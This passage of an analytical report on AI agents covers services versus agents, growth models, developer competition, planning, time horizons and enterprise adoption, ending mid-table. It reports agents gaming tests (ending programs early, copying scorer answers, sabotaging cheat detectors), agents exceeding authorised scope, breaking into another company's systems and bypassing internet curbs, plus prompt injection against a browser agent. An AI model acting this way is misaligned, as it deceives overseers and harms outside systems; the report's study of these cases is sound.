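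The main difficulty is how the services fit together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems. Together they work to raise the company's earnings, although none of them does so alone. People could do some of these jobs as a check, but they would face the same pressure as Gwern's share traders. Drexler does not claim that agents pose no danger. The later discussion post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

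Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments are aimed at agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals. The agents on sale in 2026 fall somewhere between those and the services Drexler describes. A turn of OpenAI's Codex, with its defined task and limited permissions, is much like one of these services. But a single general model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions, where many people would have expected separate specialised products. The limits on each task are also a commercial choice, and developers can sell more by extending them.

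Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues propose a more radical separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own, and developers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists with their research. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

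Unlike Karnofsky in 2012, Bengio does not predict that his design will become the default. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it, which suggests that he did not expect the market to do so on its own. The guardrail may have better commercial prospects, because companies that want to use agents could buy it to add to them. Researchers using a Scientist AI would lose some of the advantages that Gwern describes, though they could run the experiments it suggested. Advice would also still be hard to separate from action, because someone with a copy could repeatedly ask which action was most likely to achieve an aim, and connect the answers to a program that carried them out. The design therefore needs controls on who can use it and how.

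### How much growth agents might add

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate the size of the incentive by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI remains an assistant to people. In "Agent World", it can do any job at least as well as a person, and agents can multiply.

Output in Tool World is Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ, where K is physical capital, L is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology and α is 0.35. AI raises output only by making researchers 10% to 90% more productive, which makes A grow faster. In Agent World the formula becomes Y = Kᵅ[A(L + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ, where N is the number of AI agents and each does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. Agents also work as researchers, which raises A. N depends on how much computing hardware the economy has and how many agents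 each unit of hardware can run. Starting at some point between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware can also raise the number of agents per unit.

Most of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The gap in growth between the two worlds has a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. It depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run and on the share of output that society invests in such hardware. In about 2% of runs, where agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce, Tool World grew slightly faster.

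By 2045, the economy of Agent World is on average about 3.6 times as large as that of Tool World, but a few extreme runs raise this average considerably. If both economies grew at their median rates for 20 years, Agent World's would be only about 1.65 times as large (1.046²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰). That is still a large difference, and it better represents a typical run.

Much of the result follows from the assumptions. Sytsma says that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy whose growth is limited by its human population. He treats agents as perfect substitutes for workers, although he cites studies in which current AI complements workers. The model leaves out the world Drexler describes, where services automate whole jobs without having goals of their own. It measures the value of replacing people rather than helping them, and some of that value might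 be available without agents.

The model's largest assumption is that developers have already solved alignment, so that agents reliably do what people want. Sytsma calculates that the benefits of Tool World that the model leaves out, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He points out that they could easily be worth that much if the alternative includes a chance of human extinction.

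These gains are to the whole economy, but a company decides by its own profits. Its interests can differ sharply from everyone else's, since a developer may collect a large share of the gains from releasing an agent early while everyone shares the risk. In the median run, letting agents start to multiply a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, and even a small part of that would give a developer a strong incentive to hurry.

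### Competition and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a useful test of whether competition forces developers to deploy every capable agent. If it did, they would never hold one back for long. In July, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

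Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the pause an expensive and admirable decision. But she reports that safety testers had told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. She attributes the release to competition. A developer that waits gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first, even if all would prefer a slower race. She expects the pressure to grow as AI takes over more AI research, because a developer that pauses for a month could then lose several months of progress. Rodriguez is arguing for regulation and her account is second-hand, but the sequence of events supports what she says about timing.

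Later events fit this pattern less well. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held back despite competition from Anthropic, which had launched a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, only days earlier.

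Restraint by one company is therefore possible, at least for a few weeks at a time and after something has gone wrong. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is harder to say how much a company gives up by such decisions, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and a company might withhold it just to protect its reputation. The incidents also involved systems that could act. A developer could avoid some of these failures by offering the same model without tools, but it would give up the part of the product that Gwern expects customers to pay for.

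Developers have also made some of their safety commitments depend on their competitors. As Rodriguez notes, OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 so that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

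## Where the ability to plan over long tasks comes from

Customers pay for agents that finish jobs, and a long job needs a plan that lasts for many steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed in 2023 that this ability would come from the software around the model, which would store a plan as text and feed it back whenever the model had to act. Developers have since found that they can also train the ability into the model by rewarding it for completing long tasks. The difference matters for safety because an overseer can read a stored plan but can't read a habit in the model's weights in the same way.

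### Planning in the harness

A model starts each query with only its weights and context, so a harness can improve planning by controlling what goes into the context. The simplest method is a stored plan. The model writes a list of steps, and the harness puts the list back into the context on later queries so the model does not have to reconstruct it. However, the list does not force the model to follow it. Fan and Lan compare modern agents with an older family of programs in which the software holds an agent to its intentions until some condition makes it reconsider. None of the modern systems they reviewed combined lasting intentions with rules for reconsidering them and the authority to switch methods.

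Other parts of the harness deal with the limited space in the context. Retrieval searches a large store for entries relevant to the current step, as the memory stream did in Smallville. When the record outgrows the context, the harness can condense it, as Codex does, or cut off the oldest part. Cutting is simpler, but the oldest part often contains the reasons for the plan. A harness can also give part of the job to a sub-agent, which has its own context. The sub-agent might read 40 files to find one function and report it in a paragraph, leaving the main agent's context free for the plan.

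Some designs divide planning itself among several calls to a model. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with six modules, modelled on functions that neuroscientists attribute to the prefrontal cortex. The modules break the task into parts, propose actions, predict their results, evaluate them, look for errors and coordinate the process. The planner did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In the paper's notation, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 have one module, labelled "reasoning". Any predicting and checking they do happens in one stream of text and was learned in training.

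### Planning in the weights

A simplified example shows how outcome-based reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work. Suppose a model has to repair faulty code and receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Each repair has a 40% chance of working. In 90% of attempts, the model makes one repair and reports that it has finished, so 40% of these attempts earn the reward. In the other 10%, it happens to run the tests before reporting and tries again if they fail, making up to three repairs in all. About 78% (1 − 0.6³) of these attempts succeed.

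If the 10% of attempts that include a test run earn an average reward of 0.78, and the other 90% earn 0.40, the overall average is about 0.44. Attempts with a test run therefore score about 0.34 above average, while the others score about 0.04 below it. Training favours above-average attempts, so the model becomes more likely to run the tests after an edit, even though no designer has written a rule about testing.

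Backtracking develops in the same way. If the fault is in another file, attempts that keep editing the wrong one earn 0, while attempts in which the model writes that its approach isn't working and opens another file sometimes earn 1. The model also learns to persist, because giving up always earns 0 and, in the pure form of the method, extra work isn't penalized. These habits help on almost any task that a program can check, so they can carry over between tasks.

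In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without first showing it examples of worked reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71% on an American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before this training. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to stop partway through a solution to re-examine earlier steps. Other researchers then found that the original model had occasionally done this too, so the rewards may have strengthened a behavior it had learned from human writing.

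Agents are now very persistent. On the 642 programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run by the same model in the same harness. In the typical failed run, the agent kept going. One would expect this from training that never rewards stopping, although the benchmark did not test what caused the habit.

### Separating the two

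Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, seem at first to suggest that planning comes from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for the same model. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress long records. In September 2026, Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

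| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter did not supply a planner, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose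 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in blaming low scores on settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later found a large effect too.

OpenAI had trained Sol with both features switched on, so much of the gain came from letting the model keep plans it had learned to make in training. In a third set-up that let Astra run code, the model built some of its own harness, including a maze solver for one game and programs that modelled moving patrols and checked its predictions.

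Comparing models in the same harness shows how much the model contributes. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% directly with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effects of the model and the harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims an even larger harness effect, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in the Strands harness against an official 30.16%. That claim is about the vendor's own product, and the two scores may not cover the same games.

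Results on programming tests are similar, with some large exceptions. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in essentially the same harness raised the share of tasks solved from 49.0% to 73.2%. Switching the older GPT-4o to Agentless, a harness designed to give the model less freedom, raised its share from 23.2% to 38.8%. Three harnesses running Opus 4 or its successor Opus 4.5 all scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

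These figures suggest that better models depend less on their harness, but a poorly matched harness can still lower their scores a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness made for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a controlled study outside programming, on general-assistant tasks, in which the choice of harness changed a model's score by up to 28 points. Small studies can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a change of harness moved one model's score by 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but chance alone could account for about 13.

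Competent harnesses often differ mainly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the choice of task 32%. Yet one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

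The contributions of the model and its harness are hard to separate completely because developers design the two together. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, notes that developers typically train a model with one main harness in mind and adjust that harness to the model's strengths. He also passes on advice to delete some of the instructions written for earlier models, since newer models may find better solutions without them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that agents built on language models would become good planners, but the harness now mostly preserves and supports plans that the model has learned to make and contributes less of the planning itself.

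### One agent or several

Sub-agents can work on several parts of a job at once, but each sees only part of the record and has to learn the rest through messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when using sub-agents helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a hybrid of coordination and debate. Using the same tools and matched computing budgets, they tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations.

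On average, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, where agents could study regulation, company filings and business operations in parallel, a coordinated team scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. A single agent scored 56.8% and a team whose agents worked separately scored 17.0%, a relative fall of 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the ingredients and finished in three steps. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

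Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In simplified form, their statistical model makes the benefit of adding agents proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. This becomes negative when P exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold is doubtful because the estimate of 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is better that the benefit shrinks as the single agent improves. If this pattern holds, better models will leave fewer tasks on which a team beats one agent with the same budget.

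A buyer with a larger budget may still want a team of agents, but costs rise quickly. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination raised both the tokens used per agent and the total. Teams can also compound mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied the extra work caused by errors by 17.2 when agents worked separately and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results, though the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

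### The growth of time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how planning ability grows. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR runs each model several times on more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, but every 89 days from 2024.

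Changes in the harness explain little of this growth. METR ran o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks with two different harnesses and measured horizons of 116 and 119 minutes for o3, and 56 and 57 minutes for Claude. A critical forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, acknowledges that METR also tested Claude Code and Codex and found no difference. The models themselves must have improved, but developers also changed their size and training data, so the trend does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

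The figures for the newest models are much less certain. METR has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In a later analysis of its methods, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that are public online. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

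The results also may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, whereas many jobs depend on colleagues and unwritten knowledge. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It adds that developers can train on any kind of task a program can grade, which makes it hard to design tests that do not overstate performance elsewhere.

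### Reliability and unattended work

A five-hour time horizon at the 50% level means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can safely work alone. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents might be equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. In that case, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was actually 27 minutes, or about 0.09h, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

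So the model was much less reliable on short tasks than Ord's rule predicts. Ord has since abandoned the rule in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which concludes that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. One possible reason is that some tasks suit a model much better than others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that has not failed after an hour is more likely to be working on a task it can do.

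Part of the gap may come from METR's method, which tends to make 80% horizons too short. When METR adjusted for errors in its estimates of task length, Opus 4.6 had horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.17, about half of what a constant risk of failure would give. METR describes the adjustment as very uncertain.

A buyer can expect an agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes to fail about one in five tasks of that length. If a job consists of five such tasks that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the agent completes the job 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Trying again helps if a test can detect the failure. Two independent attempts would raise an 80% success rate to 96%, but GPT-5's results suggest that a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first.

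METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. Even if its risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, Opus 4.5 would reach 98% only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. Its weak record on short tasks suggests that the real limit was shorter. This is another reason to expect unattended agents to appear first where errors are easy to find and reverse.

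Newer models have longer horizons at both the 50% and 80% success rates, but the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon affects how soon agents become reliable. If horizons double every 89 days and the ratio is 0.09, models reach a given task length at 80% success about ten months after they reach it at 50%. With a ratio of 0.32, the delay would be about five months.

### Rewards inside the language agent

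In their safety claims, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted written goals with reward functions, but current agents have both. In the code-repair example, suppose one attempt in a hundred changes the tests so that they pass and leaves the fault in place. The reward is misspecified because it is always 1 for these attempts, well above the average of 0.44, so training makes them more common whatever the prompt asks for. The model may instead learn the general aim of satisfying whatever checks its work, which is a form of goal misgeneralization. That aim gives good results until the agent meets an unsound check.

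Researchers documented several such cases in 2025. In March, OpenAI reported that a model training on programming tasks had learned to end the program before all the tests ran, which the system counted as a pass. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's o3, given a task that rewarded fast code, searched the running program for an answer that the scorer had already computed and returned it. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected a language model's common sense to prevent tricks like flipping the Lego brick, but o3 used its trick even though it could recognise that the trick was wrong.

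In November, Anthropic published an experiment on how far such habits spread. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Because the researchers had told the model how to cheat, the experiment shows that such habits can spread but doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary training.

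Testers now routinely look for models that exploit the scoring. METR uses software and human reviewers to find runs in which this has happened, and corrects the results. In January 2026 it changed or removed some of its tasks, partly because they were easy to exploit. Agents also continued to exceed their written limits in 2026. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Training that rewards persistence and fails to penalise overstepping would encourage such behaviour, though OpenAI's finding does not prove that rewards were responsible.

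Written goals still influence how models behave. In Anthropic's experiment, telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still exploited them. The instruction changed what the model learned from being rewarded for the exploits. Instructions also affect models after training. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

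A written goal also gives an overseer a standard for judging what the agent does. If an agent is told to repair code and weakens a test instead, anyone who sees this can tell that it has not followed the instruction. The boat in CoastRunners had no such instruction, and it was doing well by its only stated measure, the score. This evidence supports some reduction in risk from stating goals in text, but not the tenfold cut in the difficulty of building safe systems that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used in their larger revision. A cut that large requires written goals to control behaviour almost completely.

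Their hope that overseers could read an agent's plans has also become harder to fulfil. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read every note Astra carried forward, while the Provider Adapter preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. Astra scored 37 points higher with the hidden reasoning. Some of that difference may come from how OpenAI trained Astra, and a model trained to rely on visible notes might do better with them. For now, a customer who insists on reading everything Astra carries forward may have to accept much weaker planning.

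## Ease of use and what organisations actually deploy

Few organisations use anything close to the planning that Astra can do. Most agents in companies follow short procedures that people laid out in advance, and a person checks the result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to spread partly because people can instruct them in ordinary language. This does make agents easier to use, but it removes only some of the difficulties, and those that remain favour designs that give the agent little freedom.

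### What plain-language instructions save

Suppose an insurer wants software to sort incoming claims. Ten years ago it would have collected thousands of past claims, paid people to label them and trained a model that could do only that task. To automate a longer procedure by reinforcement learning, it would also have needed a reward function and a simulated office for the agent to practise in. With a language model, someone writes a page of instructions, tries them on last month's claims and rewrites the parts that work badly. The same model can sort job applications if given different instructions.

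A simple formula shows where the saving falls. Let S be the hours it takes to set up a system and n the number of tasks it will do. A person would need T hours for each task. With the system, someone spends i hours instructing it and v hours checking the result, and with probability f the result is useless and the person has to do the task anyway. The system saves time if

S/n + i + v + fT < T.

Special training makes S large, so automating a task this way is worthwhile only when n is also large. Plain-language instructions can reduce S to a few hours, which makes automation worthwhile even for tasks that come up a few dozen times.

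Companies seem to choose set-ups that take little work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Of the 20 teams, 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training, five fine-tuned a model on examples for at least some clients, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. In the survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand or with some help from a model, and about half of the systems used prompts of fewer than 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. The systems covered 26 fields, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services.

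The interviewed teams also disliked special training because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Written instructions have a milder form of this problem, because they come to depend on one model's behaviour and can stop working with a new one. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

### The costs that remain

Making an agent easier to instruct doesn't reduce v, the time spent checking, and does little to reduce f, the chance of failure. If a task takes a person an hour, instructions take five minutes and one result in five is useless, the agent saves time only if checking takes less than 43 minutes. A programmer may be able to check the result in a minute by running tests, but a lawyer checking a research memo may have to reread most of the cases, which would leave almost no time saved. The formula also applies only if checking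 catches every failure, and a mistake that gets through can do far more harm than the loss of an hour.

People still do most of this checking. Among the 31 deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues have data on checking, 74% relied on people to judge the output, 52% used another model and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of its decisions. In two cases, experts reviewed all the results that the judge rated with low confidence and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of test questions. One team, whose system seeks insurers' approval for medical treatment, learned of some errors only when the clinic lost money or a patient's approval was delayed.

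An agent that can act also needs access to the company's systems, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams limit the possible damage by giving the agent read-only access. One such agent investigates faults in a live service and writes a report, and an engineer decides how to respond. Other teams let the agent change an isolated copy of the system, and the changes must pass automatic checks before they reach the real one. Old software and existing security rules limited what several agents could do. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 wrote their own harness instead of adopting an outside framework, partly because the frameworks did not fit their systems and partly because the basic loop is easy to write.

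Plain-language instruction also creates a security problem. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so a web page or email can include a sentence that the model treats as a command, an attack called prompt injection. A classifier that can only output one of ten labels may misclassify a claim, but no text in the claim can make it send out a customer list. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and found documented prompt-injection weaknesses in two of the five that operate a web browser. In one of them, Perplexity's Comet, security researchers showed that text on a malicious page could act as a command and that an attacker could extract data from connected services.

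When something goes wrong with an agent, it may be unclear who is responsible. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets a business create an agent by filling in a template. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model. Such platforms generally leave customers to choose the safeguards and to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A business that can set up an agent in an afternoon may therefore become responsible for behaviour it cannot examine.

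### How many organisations use agents

The broadest figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks a sample of American employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results from the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the share as 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025.

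Older figures are not comparable because the question used to cover only AI used in "producing goods or services", and in November 2025 the Bureau extended it to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question in September 2025. About 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026, and 40.7% by October. In October the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

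The Bureau counts any kind of AI, including voice recognition, so these figures set a rough ceiling on the share of firms that knowingly use agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that most adopters use AI narrowly. Some 57% of them had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to take them over. Counting firms also understates how many people work with AI, because most firms are small. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Some employees also use AI without any decision by their employer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025.

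*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026. Among those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents (using them beyond trials) in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

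An organisation that scales agents in one function may still use them for very little of its work. No more than about 12% of respondents reported scaled agents in any single function. Across the whole organisation, 47% said theirs was scaling chatbots, compared with about 20% for agents and a similar share for coding agents. The share crediting AI with any effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025. The survey does support the argument from ease of use in one respect, since 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some piece of software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. All these figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

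Small businesses favour chatbots even more strongly. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), an article mainly about rural owners, reports that 86% of small-business owners who use AI rely on chatbots and 18% use agents. The figures come from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's own training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These graduates are probably keener on new methods than most owners. A chatbot needs no access to the company's systems, so a buyer who cares mainly about convenience has good reason not to move on to agents.

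### Workflows, general agents, teams and small models

Among the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, the most common pattern for products called agents was a fixed workflow, which 16 teams used. In one medical insurance system, for example, the software always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but cannot change the sequence. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has a loop in which the model can change its strategy after seeing the results. Some fixed workflows have such a loop within individual steps, but others may have none, so surveys of "agents" probably include some systems that don't meet this definition.

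Workflows suit repeated procedures whose steps the company already knows, and buyers who must answer for each step. Workflows also keep runs short. Of 60 deployed systems in the survey, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% fewer than five. Builders said they had deliberately given up some capability to make their systems easier to control. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with thorough automatic tests. Pan and colleagues found many participants through professional networks and agent-building events, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, yet even they kept their agents on short procedures.

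A single general agent with tools suits work whose steps nobody can list in advance but whose results are easy to check. Programming is the main example. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. Nearly half concerned software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. This count exaggerates programming's lead, because one coding job can involve hundreds of calls, but an earlier survey of products found a similar pattern. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) listed 67 agents available at the end of 2024, and 50 of them specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer.

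Teams of agents suit work that divides into independent parts, such as the financial analysis in which Kim and colleagues found a large gain. They appeal mainly to large companies that can afford the extra computing. Support for connecting agents to tools is much more common than support for connecting them to one another. Of the 30 products in the 2025 index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving a model access to tools and data. Six support the Agent-to-Agent protocol, and all six are platforms for businesses. These counts are only indirect evidence of how widely teams are used, because a developer can run a team inside one product without using either standard.

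Researchers at NVIDIA argued in 2025 that most of the calls an agent makes to its model are narrow and repetitive, so a small specialised model can handle them at lower cost. A company can train the small model on records of those calls and keep a large one for the harder requests. This raises S in the formula above but lowers the running cost, so it makes sense when n is very large.

Practice in 2025 gave the idea limited support. Seventeen of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues used closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they described running costs as negligible beside the wages of doctors or senior engineers. One team instead tuned an open model to maintain infrastructure, because it had a heavy workload and already owned the hardware. Of the four teams with strict limits on response time, three tuned their models. Another team sent simple subtasks to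 small models and difficult ones to a large model. Cost may matter more now, since about one in five respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

| Pattern | Tasks that favour it | Buyers that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
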